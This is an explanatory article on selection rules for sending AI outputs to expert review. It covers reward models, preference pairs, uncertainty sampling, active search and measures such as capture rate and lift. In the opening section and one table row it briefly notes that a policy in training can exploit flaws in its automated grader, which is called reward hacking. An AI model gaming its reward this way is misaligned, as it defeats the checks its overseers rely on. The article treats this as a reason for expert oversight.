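# Selecting which model outputs to send for expert review

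## What a selection rule is and how its worth is measured

Selecting outputs for expert review means deciding which of an AI system's many outputs an expert should check when the expert has time for only a few. Developers who train language models face this problem because they need human judgments of the models' answers, and judgments from doctors, lawyers or senior programmers are slow and expensive to collect. Organisations that use a model face it because they want to catch wrong answers before a customer acts on them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual situation in these organisations, in which an assistant produces more answers than people can review and every answer below the cutoff of the review queue goes out unchecked.

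The *policy* is the model whose outputs are under review. An automated grader scores all of its outputs, which costs little. The grader can be a *reward model*, which developers train on human judgments to give each output a number, or an *AI judge*, a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. The *pool* is the set of outputs from which someone picks a few for expert review, and the *expert budget* is the number of outputs the expert can review (or the hours available). Experts are still needed because automated graders make mistakes, and a policy in training can learn to score high by exploiting those mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

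### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most of the human judgments that train a reward model are *preference pairs*, in which a reviewer sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. It gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

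To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden reward, $r_1$ or $r_2$, and the chance that a reviewer prefers answer 1 depends only on the gap between them:

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 2 and 1 therefore predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101, so the data determine only differences in reward. Since both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, the pairs don't determine how the reward of an answer to one prompt compares with the reward of an answer to another. Any rule that ranks answers to different prompts by raw reward depends on that comparison.

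Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network so that the choices people made become likely. For each pair, the training loss is $-\ln\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the reward of the preferred answer and $r_l$ that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer's reward is higher by 1 and 1.31 when it is lower by 1, and the correction is larger in the second case. Developers then train the policy to produce answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs.

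### A score and a way of choosing

A *selection rule* consists of a score for every item in the pool and a way of using the scores to make a choice that fits the budget. The simplest way is to sort the items by score and take the top of the list. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, study a rule of this kind that sends the expert the answers with the lowest confidence scores and breaks ties at the cutoff at random. They point out that only the order of the scores matters. Confidence scores can all be far too high without harming the selection, as long as wrong answers rank below right ones.

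Sorting outputs by score only once is often too crude. In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) chose images in rounds of 100 and retrained their image classifier after each round, so that new labels could change the next scores. A sorted list can also fill up with near-copies. When Coleman and colleagues applied one rule that ranks by score to 10 billion photographs, the resulting classifier was poor, and they suspect that the rule kept picking redundant images. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) cover dozens of selection rules, which they call "acquisition functions". They write that a good score may need to include diversity, how easy the question is for the reviewer, and how long the reviewer must wait for it. Few of the rules they survey plan a varied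 batch, because the computation becomes intractable.

Rules can also have several stages. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests one such rule on preference pairs. The rule starts with a batch of prompts and several answers from the policy to each. It keeps the prompts where the answers had the lowest average log-probability, meaning that the policy gave the least probability to what it wrote. From those prompts it takes the pairs with the widest gap in reward, until the labelling budget runs out. The paper compares this rule with drawing the same number of pairs at random, which is the baseline for every other rule as well.

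### Two purposes that can favour different items

An expert's verdict on an output can serve as a training label that improves the reward model, or it can identify a bad output that someone then corrects. *Active learning* means choosing items for training. In *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) gave the name *active search* to finding as many members of one class as possible, with fraud detection as an example.

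Suppose a model gives output A a 95% chance of being bad and output B a 50% chance. An expert who wants to find bad outputs and has one review left should review A. Garnett and colleagues prove that this greedy choice is the best final pick. If the goal is to get labels for training, the classic rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the output closest to 50%, so the expert should review B. Under the model's probabilities, the expected information from a label is one bit for B and about 0.29 bits for A.

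How much the best rule differs between the two purposes depends on the pool. Coleman and colleagues measured both on the same images. They used 2,000 labels for each of 450 rare concepts in the ImageNet collection, none of which appeared in more than about 0.2% of the pool. Picking the most uncertain images and picking the likeliest examples of the concept produced about equally good classifiers, which scored 0.695 and 0.693, compared with 0.436 for random selection and 0.699 for a fully labelled pool. But the uncertainty rule found 57.2% of the true examples, while the likeliest-example rule found 74.5%. On a second collection, OpenImages, both rules found about 35%.

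So for rare classes, a rule built for search may work nearly as well for training. This is probably because both rules bring in far more positives than a random draw would. When a class makes up 0.2% of the pool, even an item with a 50% chance of belonging to it is far more likely to be positive than a random item. Older work on text fits this. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015), on document review, summarises a comparison by Lewis and Gale in which uncertainty sampling generally did better when relevant documents were common, and picking the likeliest relevant documents worked well when they were rare.

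The purposes also mix over time, because what an expert learns early helps the search later. Garnett and colleagues show this with a three-item example, and the numbers here are added for illustration. Two outputs share a cause and are either both bad, with probability 0.4, or both fine. A third, unrelated output is bad with probability 0.5. The expert can review two outputs. Starting with the output most likely to be bad means reviewing the third output and then one of the linked pair, which finds an expected 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 bad outputs. If the expert instead starts with one of the linked pair, then reviews the other if the first is bad and the third output if it is fine, the expected number is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

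Even people who agree on the training purpose disagree about which preference pairs serve it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label, whereas the rule that Oh and colleagues tested selects the pairs with the widest gaps.

### Measuring a rule that chooses training labels

For training, the natural measure is a curve of test accuracy against the number of labels. Developers set aside preference pairs that the reward model never trains on, and count how often it gives the higher reward to the answer the reviewer preferred. They repeat the count after 500 labels, 1,000 labels and so on, for a model trained on pairs the rule selected and for one trained on randomly selected pairs. If random selection needs 4,000 pairs to reach some accuracy and the rule needs 3,000, the rule saves a quarter of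 the expert's work. The test pairs have to be drawn at random from the pool, or the curve describes only the kind of item the rule tends to pick.

Accuracy has a ceiling well short of 100% because reviewers disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues cite two language-model projects in which people judging the same pair agreed about 73% of the time. The ceiling this implies depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair is equally contested, about 84% of reviewers side with the majority on each pair, and a model that always picks the majority's answer scores 84%. If everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and reviewers split evenly on the rest, the ceiling is 73%. Guessing scores 50%, so a selection rule has less room to improve accuracy than a scale from 0 to 100 suggests.

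Some researchers replace accuracy with the log-likelihood of the held-out choices, which also penalises a model for being confidently wrong. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses it to compare active and random variants of several algorithms on 12 simulated control tasks. Most of those experiments used artificial labels, computed from a known reward. In a further test with labels from crowd workers, none of the active variants beat its random counterpart, which is a reason to check where the labels behind any learning curve came from.

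### Measuring a rule that finds bad outputs

Three measures capture most of how well a selection rule finds bad outputs. To define them, suppose the pool holds $N$ outputs, $W$ of them bad, and the expert reviews $B$ outputs and finds $H$ bad ones.

- Precision is $H/B$, the share of reviewed outputs that turn out bad.
- Capture rate is $H/W$, the share of all bad outputs that the expert sees.
- Lift is precision divided by the base rate $W/N$, or equally capture rate divided by the budget share $B/N$. Random selection has an expected lift of 1.

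The table below assumes a pool of 10,000 outputs, 200 of them bad, and a budget of 500 reviews. The middle row shows a rule with 10% precision, and the bottom row shows a perfect rule.

| Selection | Bad found | Precision | Capture rate | Lift | Bad left unseen | Error rate among the unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 10 | 2% | 5% | 1 | 190 | 2.0% |
| Rule | 50 | 10% | 25% | 5 | 150 | 1.6% |
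| Perfect | 200 | 40% | 100% | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Lift is a good measure of how efficiently the expert's time is used. Someone reviewing at random would have to read about 2,500 outputs to find the same 50 errors. It is a poor measure of how well users are protected, because here a rule with a lift of 5 reduces the error rate among unreviewed outputs only from 2.0% to 1.6%. Gulati and Wunder prove the identity behind that last column: the remaining error rate equals the base rate × (1 − capture rate) / (1 − budget share), here 0.02 × 0.75 / 0.95. Once the base rate and budget are known, the capture rate and remaining error rate can be calculated from each other, so they are not separate evidence.

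The number of bad outputs in a random draw of 500 varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a rule that finds 15 in a single trial may be no better than random selection.

In a real experiment, Gulati and Wunder had Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter open model from Google, solve 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and 6.1% of its answers were wrong. With a budget of 5%, selecting answers by the model's own scores for them caught 26.3% of the errors, a lift of about 5. Selecting them with a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations, caught 48.7%, a lift of nearly 10.

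Such numbers allow reliable comparisons only between rules that share a pool and a budget. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, got 49.4% of its answers wrong on MATH, a harder benchmark, and the probe caught 10.1% of the errors at a 5% budget. That is about the most any rule could catch by reviewing 5% of a pool in which half the answers are wrong, so almost every answer the probe flagged was an error. Lift in that pool cannot exceed about 2.

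The review budget matters because the best rule at one budget may not be the best at another. Many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly drawn wrong one. Gulati and Wunder show that, at a given error rate, the AUROC amounts to the average capture rate over every budget from zero to the whole pool, so a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. For Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, the judge had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 against 0.858, a gap within the noise), yet at 5% review the probe caught 40.2% of errors and the judge 30.8%. By 20% review the difference had disappeared. The capture rate at 5% is therefore a more useful measure than the AUROC for an organisation that can review only 5% of answers.

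Capture rate counts all bad outputs equally, so it doesn't show which kinds of error a rule catches or whether an expert can correct them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that, on financial question answering, rules based on the model's outputs caught between 7% and 25% of the wrong answers that the model gave with confidence. Random selection would catch 20% at the same budget, so some of the rules did worse than random selection on these errors. In a test pool of 720 answers, where Park and colleagues had planted 360 wrong ones, two queues of 144 reviews each caught about 40% of the wrong answers, the most that 144 reviews could catch. The available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the answers in one queue but only about 43 in the other.

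*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a paper on correcting two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, measures the accuracy of the whole dataset, which is closer to what a team ultimately wants, and plots it against the share that a human has reviewed and corrected. In the 10,000-output example, the curve starts at 98%. After 500 reviews, it reaches 98.1% with random order and 98.5% with the rule. The method assumes that the reviewer never makes mistakes, so it overstates the accuracy achieved with any order of review.

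All of these measures for finding bad outputs, except precision, require knowing $W$, the number of bad outputs in the pool, including the ones nobody looked at. On a benchmark, $W$ can be counted because the answers are known. In live use, it can only be estimated reliably by reviewing some outputs at random, so most systems need a *random slice* of the budget, whatever rule governs the rest.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists the classic families of rules for choosing which examples to label for training, including uncertainty, disagreement within a committee of models, and expected change to the model. Newer rules for reviewing language-model outputs use rewards, the policy's own confidence, or the harm an error would do.

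| Rule | Question about each output |
|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | Is the model's predicted label close to a coin toss? |
| Ignorance, kept apart from ambiguity | Would more labels settle this, or do competent reviewers simply differ? |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | Do several reward models for the same task score it differently? |
| Disagreement between AI judges | Do different judges, or a judge and the policy, reach different verdicts? |
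| The policy's confidence and consistency | Does the policy give its answer a low probability, or a different answer on a second try? |
| Highest reward | Is the reward so high that the output may be exploiting a flaw in the reward model? |
| Novelty | How far does it lie from everything reviewers have already labelled? |
| Expected change | How much would its label move the model? |
| Expected stakes | How much harm would follow if it were wrong and nobody checked? |

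## Uncertainty: reviewing the outputs the model is least sure about

Uncertainty sampling sends the expert the items whose labels a model predicts with the least confidence. Developers use several uncertainty scores, which differ in which model's uncertainty they measure.

| Score | Formula | Reviewed first | Whose uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the predicted label | $-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$ | Highest | The classifier or AI judge that predicts the label |
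| Closeness to one half | $\lvert P-\tfrac12\rvert$ | Lowest | The same model, when there are only two labels |
| Reward gap in a preference pair | $\lvert r_1-r_2\rvert$ | Lowest | The reward model |
| Entropy of the policy's answers to prompt $x$ | $-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\ln\pi(y\mid x)$ | Highest | The policy, which gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ |

With two possible labels, the first two scores put items in the same order. For more labels, the University of Maryland's lecture slides *Active Learning* (2014) list two other options. Least confidence is one minus the probability of the most likely label, and the margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. Suppose an AI judge grades answers as correct, partly correct or wrong. It gives answer A probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and answer B 40%, 30% and 30%. The margin rule selects A, because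 its top two grades tie. Least confidence selects B, because its top grade has a probability of only 40%. Entropy also selects B, at 1.57 bits against 1 bit for A.

Selecting the pairs with the smallest reward gap applies the one-half rule to preference pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means a 55% chance that the reviewer prefers the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance.

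The last score in the table measures the policy's uncertainty. Developers can estimate it by sampling a few answers and averaging their negative log-probabilities. A prompt such as "suggest a name for my cat" scores high because the policy can give many different names, which may all be fine. Whether varied answers to a factual question are a sign of error is a separate question. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested combines this kind of filter with *wide* reward gaps, so it selects cases where the policy is uncertain and the reward model is confident.

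### Finding a boundary with ten labels

Such rules rest on the idea, described in *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010), that a learning algorithm may need fewer labels if it can choose which examples to learn from. The standard illustration is a boundary on a line. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 answers in order of length, and an expert who never makes a mistake rejects every answer up to some length and accepts every longer one.

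The expert labels answer 500 first. If it is bad, the boundary lies above it, and the expert labels answer 750 next. Each label halves the range, and since the boundary has 1,001 possible positions, ten labels are enough ($2^{10}=1{,}024$). Uncertainty sampling makes the same choices, because a model trained on one bad answer and one longer good answer is least sure about the answer halfway between them. Labeling ten randomly chosen answers would typically leave about 180 answers undecided.

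The saving grows with the accuracy required. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states that, in general, the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ with random examples and to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with binary search. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many labels with random examples, but only one more label with binary search.

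### What the example takes for granted

The example assumes that labels near the boundary are reliable. Suppose the true boundary is at 700 and the expert wrongly accepts answer 500. The search moves below 500 and never returns, so it ends about 200 answers from the true boundary even if every later label is right. If the expert makes a mistake 10% of the time, all ten labels are right in 35% of searches.

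Asking about each item several times helps, but the number of labels needed depends on how the expert's accuracy changes near the boundary. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes a search that labels each point repeatedly until the majority is clear. If the expert stays clearly better than chance right up to the boundary, the number of labels grows only with the square of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the distance from the true boundary. If the expert's accuracy instead falls linearly towards 50%, the bound grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes four times as many labels. Choosing which items to label can still beat random selection when labels are noisy. In a case with logistic noise, the kind that Bradley–Terry assumes, *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that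 about $\log N\cdot\log\log N$ chosen labels are as useful as at least the order of $N$ random ones.

Experts often disagree about items near the model's decision boundary. In *Using Error Decay Prediction to Overcome Practical Issues of Deep Active Learning*, Chang, Vembu and colleagues (2019) warn that uncertainty sampling may pick outliers or examples that annotators find ambiguous, fill the dataset with wrong labels, and do much worse than random selection. They instead pick items whose error is likely to fall with more labels, which requires distinguishing items the model hasn't yet learned to handle from items that are ambiguous.

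Calibration matters too, meaning that items given a 70% probability should turn out positive 70% of the time. Exaggerating every gap fivefold doesn't change which pairs are selected, because selection depends only on the order of the gaps, but overconfidence on only some pairs can. Suppose that in 150 of 1,500 pairs the reward model scores the longer answer 3 points higher, which implies 95% confidence, but reviewers prefer the shorter one 60% of the time. With a budget of 150 labels, near-tie selection would choose none of these pairs. A random sample of the same size would include about 15 of them, and reviewers would disagree with the reward model on about nine. If the model were calibrated, they would disagree on fewer than one on average.

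The true pattern must also have the form that the model assumes, which here is a single cutoff between bad and good answers. Suppose instead that answers 1–450 are bad, 451–500 good, 501–525 bad and the rest good. The best single cutoff is after 450, with 25 mistakes. If the search starts from a bad answer at 350 and a good one at 700, the first midpoint, 525, is bad. Everything above it is good, so the search settles on 525, with 50 mistakes. More labels around 525 would only confirm the wrong cutoff. Starting from 300 and 800, the same procedure finds 450. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) reports that A², an early algorithm for such imperfect cases, keeps the logarithmic saving in labels only while the target error is more than 16 times the best cutoff's error. In this example, that means a target error above 40%, which is too high to be useful.

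Finally, the pool has to contain something worth labelling. After its threshold example, *Activized Learning* (2011) gives a second in which the learner may first have to find a positive item. Its algorithm uses half the labelling budget on the first items in the sequence, without choosing among them. If all are negative, it stops and classifies every item as negative. Suppose only answers 601–605 out of 1,000 are bad. Random reviewing takes 167 labels on average to find one of them, and binary search then finds both ends of the group with fewer than 20 more. Near-tie selection has a similar problem with duplicates. Two answers that differ by a comma have almost no reward gap, so they go to the top of the list, but the expert's choice between them teaches the reward model nothing.

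### Text classification in 2018 and 2019

When researchers were starting to use uncertainty sampling with neural networks, *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Siddhant and Lipton, 2018) tested it in more than 40 experiments. These covered sentence classification, named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations) and semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom). Each run began with a random 2% of the data and added 2% per round, up to half. Uncertainty sampling beat random selection throughout, and rules based on disagreement usually did better. In entity recognition, both kinds of rule reached 98–99% of full-data performance with 20% of the labels, whereas random selection needed 50%. The reduction in labels was smaller for sentence classification.

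Siddhant and Lipton point out that a team with a new task has only one chance to choose a selection rule, because it can't compare rules after spending its budget. Reliability therefore matters as much as the average gain. In the same year, *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) found much less reliability. The best rule varied across datasets and domains, and a rule that led early did not always stay ahead. Data selected with one model often trained a different, later model worse than a random sample of the same size. This is a serious drawback because expert labels are expensive and remain in use after the model that selected them is replaced. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) later found that such transfer between transformer models was generally reasonable, but on most datasets it worked in some cases and failed in others.

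Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019), in *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, tested whether uncertainty sampling produces an unbalanced dataset. They ran 2,304 experiments on eight datasets of 120,000 to 3.6 million texts, using FastText (a small neural classifier) and Naive Bayes (a classic word-counting method). Batches chosen with Naive Bayes often contained too many examples of some classes, while those chosen with FastText were nearly balanced. Over a whole run, both models collected balanced samples.

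The selected texts were still concentrated near the classification boundary, as expected from the threshold argument. Prabhu and colleagues compared them with the support vectors of a second classifier, which are the examples that fix the position of its boundary. On four datasets, the selected texts included 45–86% of these examples, against 9–21% for a random sample. With FastText, the rule beat random selection at every batch size tested. With Naive Bayes, it was sometimes worse than random, and on some datasets a different random start led to a very different selection.

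All these experiments treated the recorded labels as correct. That assumption was close to true, because many of the labels, such as the topic of a news story, leave little room for dispute. It is much less reliable for preference pairs.

### The case for near-ties in preference learning

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a majority vote of three reviewers picks the better of two answers 96% of the time when their scores differ by 2. When the scores differ by 0.2, it takes about 270 votes to reach 95%. Each vote on the near-tie gives more information about the size of the gap. The information per vote is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a reviewer prefers answer 1, and it is about 0.25 for the near-tie and 0.10 for the wide gap. But the near-tie's gap is ten times smaller, so it is much harder to tell which answer is better.

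*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* justifies spending labels there by setting a demanding goal: predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair in the pool, with high probability. It represents each pair by a vector $z$, the difference between the two answers' features, and assumes that the true reward gap is a linear function of it, $z^\top\theta^*$. The ideal plan divides the labels among pairs in shares $\lambda$ that solve

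$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{z}\;\frac{\lVert z\rVert_{H(\lambda,\theta^*)^{-1}}}{\lvert z^\top\theta^*\rvert}$$

The numerator is proportional to the statistical error in the estimated gap under that plan, and the denominator is the true gap. $H$ measures the information in the labels. Older designs minimise only the numerator, so they keep labelling pairs with imprecise estimates even after the preferred answer is clear.

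The true gaps are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them from a first batch and then works in rounds, dropping pairs whose estimated gap is safely far from zero. Its statistical guarantee requires that the choice of pairs not depend on the labels used for the final estimate, so at the end it sends every pair selected in those rounds for labelling again, which nearly doubles the number of labels needed.

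The paper proves that the number of labels grows with $\rho^*$, the square of the minimised ratio, ignoring logarithmic factors and terms that do not depend on the smallest gap. It also proves a lower bound on the number of labels needed by any method with the same guarantee, and $\rho^*$ matches this bound up to a factor that depends on the largest gap. The factor is about 3 if no gap exceeds 3, and about 19 if gaps reach 5. In an example with $d$ unrelated pairs, one pair has a gap of $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule based only on precision needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while the paper's simpler greedy rule needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the precision rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

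The greedy rule scores each pair by the half-width of its confidence interval minus the size of its estimated gap. This differs from picking the nearest tie:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Greedy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Near-tie selection picks B, a width-based rule picks A, and the greedy rule picks C, whose interval must shrink the most to exclude zero.

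The experiments used Gemma 2, a small open model, to turn response pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data into vectors, and trained only a linear scoring layer on top. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule had the highest test accuracy. Plain near-tie selection lagged at first and then nearly caught up. Each trained scorer then picked the answer it scored highest out of eight for each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models rated the greedy rule's picks higher on average, though some of the confidence intervals included no difference.

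Plain near-tie selection failed badly in a simulation with 100 artificial pairs. It used most of its labels on 40 near-ties that all differed in the same direction, so the estimates for many of the 60 easy pairs stayed imprecise. The evidence supports selecting near-ties only when the selection also uses a measure of how much the model still has to learn about each pair.

The goal is also open to question because it counts every pair equally. Predicting the wrong winner means agreeing with 45% of reviewers instead of 55% when the gap is 0.2, but with 12% instead of 88% when the gap is 2. The paper leaves open how a better reward model translates into a better policy.

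### Preference variance favours wide gaps

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, start from the policy and select prompts for DPO, which trains it directly on preference pairs. For each prompt they sample five answers, score them with a reward model, and compute the predicted preference for every pair. The preference variance is

$$\mathrm{PVar}[x]=\mathrm{Var}\big[\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big]$$

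By symmetry the average prediction is one half, so the variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from one half. If all five answers earn the same reward, the variance is 0. If three earn a high reward and two a much lower one, 60% of the comparisons are nearly certain and the variance is about 0.15. The maximum is 0.25. Guo and colleagues give "Are you an AI assistant?" as a low-variance prompt, because its answers are all much alike, and a request for help with hacking as a high-variance one, because answers range from refusal to full compliance. The rule therefore favours prompts whose answers the reward model scores very differently, whereas near-tie selection favours answers with similar scores.

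The training gradient from a prompt is provably at most a constant times $\mathrm{PVar}^{1/3}$. A prompt with very low variance therefore can't change the policy much, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a high-variance prompt will. When the variance is computed in advance, the bound has extra error terms that make it useless if the external reward model and the policy's implicit reward differ by more than 0.125 on any single answer.

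In the experiments, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance usually produced better policies than training on a random half. For Llama 3.1 8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 36.2% on both datasets, against 34.9% and 33.6% for random halves. For Mistral 7B, the gains were 0.2 and 3.4 points. Standard errors were typically 1 to 2 points, so several of the individual gains could be due to chance, although nearly all the differences favored the high-variance half. The reward model also supplied the labels in these runs, so the experiments didn't measure any effect on experts' time.

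A separate test used the existing labels of the UltraFeedback dataset. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on all of them. Guo and colleagues call these labels human, but the dataset's creators collected its ratings from GPT-4. The test did not include a random 10% for comparison, so the result could mean that a small sample is enough, however it is chosen.

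Prompts with high reward variance may well be useful for training a policy, but they are probably not where an expert's judgment adds most. If the reward model is calibrated, an expert will agree with it on 95% of pairs whose rewards differ by 3, so the reward model could have supplied nearly all of those labels itself.

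## Ambiguity and ignorance: the two kinds of uncertainty

A model may predict a 50% chance that reviewers will accept an answer because competent reviewers split evenly on it, in which case more labels will only confirm the split. Or nearly all reviewers would agree, but the model has seen too few labels to predict their verdict. Uncertainty sampling puts both kinds of answer at the top of the list because it uses only the predicted probability.

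*Ambiguity* is uncertainty that remains no matter how many labels developers collect, and *ignorance* is uncertainty that more labels would remove. The technical terms are aleatoric uncertainty ("relating to chance") and epistemic uncertainty ("relating to knowledge"), respectively. If the labels are for training, an expert's time is better spent on outputs where the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

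### Splitting the entropy

Telling the two apart takes more than one model. After any amount of training data, many settings of a model's weights still fit the labels reasonably well. Let $\theta$ stand for one such setting, which gives label $y$ on item $x$ the probability $p(y\mid x,\theta)$. The overall prediction is the average over all plausible settings, and its entropy splits exactly into two parts:

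$$\underbrace{H[y\mid x]}_{\text{total uncertainty}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y\mid x,\theta]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}+\underbrace{I[y;\theta\mid x]}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

The ambiguity term is the entropy of each setting's predictions, averaged over the settings. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is the expected information one label gives about which setting is right. $I$ is large when the settings make confident but conflicting predictions.

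Here are two items with the same average prediction, 0.5:

| Item | Predictions of the plausible settings | Total (bits) | Ambiguity (bits) | Ignorance (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Half 0.05, half 0.95 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Suppose an expert accepts both. The prediction for A stays at 0.5, because every setting gave acceptance the same probability. For B, the settings that predicted 0.95 go from half of the total weight to 95%, and the average prediction rises from 0.5 to about 0.9.

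*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) proposed selecting the items with the highest mutual information, a rule known as BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Earlier methods had the same aim but calculated how much each possible label would reduce the uncertainty about the weights. For 10,000 candidate items with yes/no labels, that means 20,000 hypothetical updates of the model. Mutual information is symmetric, so Houlsby and colleagues could compute it from the predicted labels without any hypothetical updates. Developers of large neural networks usually approximate the plausible weight settings with an ensemble of separately trained models. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes the resulting estimate as standard for active learning.

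Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD on small classification and preference datasets. Selection by total entropy did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes. On many of the real datasets, entropy did as well as BALD, and they concluded that those datasets contain little noise. So the benefit of separating ignorance from ambiguity depends on how much ambiguity the pool contains. Preference data probably contain a lot, given how often two reviewers pick different answers.

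A model that generates text can also be uncertain about which of several correct wordings to use, which is neither ambiguity nor ignorance. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Multiple Correct Outputs* (Jedoui, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that must say what a dog in a photograph is wearing. "Glasses", "spectacles" and "a pair of glasses" are all right, but a model that spreads its probability over them has high entropy. The paper's method therefore measures spread in a space where paraphrases lie close together. It runs the model up to 20 times with random parts of the network switched off, and sends the expert the questions whose internal representations vary most between runs. Jedoui and colleagues report that this method was five times as cost-efficient as existing strategies on one dataset and three times on another.

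### Why a near-tie can teach a lot or nothing

Item A is consistent with the case for near-ties in the previous section, even though a label on a known coin flip provides no information. We argued there that a label on a near-tie is the most informative about a reward model, because it helps determine the model's weights, which affect every pair in the pool.

Suppose again that the reward gap is a linear function of the difference between the two answers' features, here called $x$. Learning from preference pairs is then a logistic regression on $x$, as *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the weights, which describes how uncertain they still are. The expected information from one label on the pair is approximately

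$$\text{gain}\approx\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(1+p(1-p)\,x^\top\Sigma x\big)\ \text{bits}$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that the reviewer prefers answer 1. This is the single-pair case of a general formula in which Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, connect many selection rules. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest for a near-tie. The factor $x^\top\Sigma x$ is the variance of the predicted reward gap, as *Feedback Coding for Active Learning* (2021) notes for logistic regression. If it is zero, so is the gain, however close the tie.

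The table compares three pairs. The last column gives the mutual information, computed by numerical integration assuming that the uncertainty about the gap is normally distributed.

| Pair | Best estimate of the gap | $p$ at that gap | Variance of the gap | Gain by the formula (bits) | Gain by integration (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known near-tie | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Uncertain near-tie | 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
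| Uncertain wide gap | 2.9 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Near-tie selection ranks the top two pairs equally, although labeling one is worth about 50 times as much as labeling the other. It also ranks the pair with the wide gap last, even though labeling that pair is worth far more than labeling the known near-tie.

An uncertain near-tie becomes a known one as labels accumulate. Each label at $p=0.5$ adds 0.25 to the reciprocal of the variance, so one label cuts a variance of 4 to 2, and 99 labels cut it to 0.04. Those labels were worth collecting because they also reduce the uncertainty about every other pair whose answers differ in a similar way. Near-duplicate answers have a feature difference of almost zero, so the formula gives them a tiny variance from the start.

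The formula is an approximation, and Kirsch and Gal warn that its underlying assumption, a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, can be arbitrarily bad. It also has no upper limit. With $p=0.5$ and a variance above 12, it gives more than one bit, which is more than a yes/no label can carry. Selecting a batch also requires accounting for overlap between items. By the formula, two copies of the uncertain near-tie are jointly worth 0.79 bits, not the 1.0 bits their separate scores add up to. Kirsch and Gal show that simpler versions, which add up the scores of single items, miss this overlap.

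### Separating the two for an AI judge

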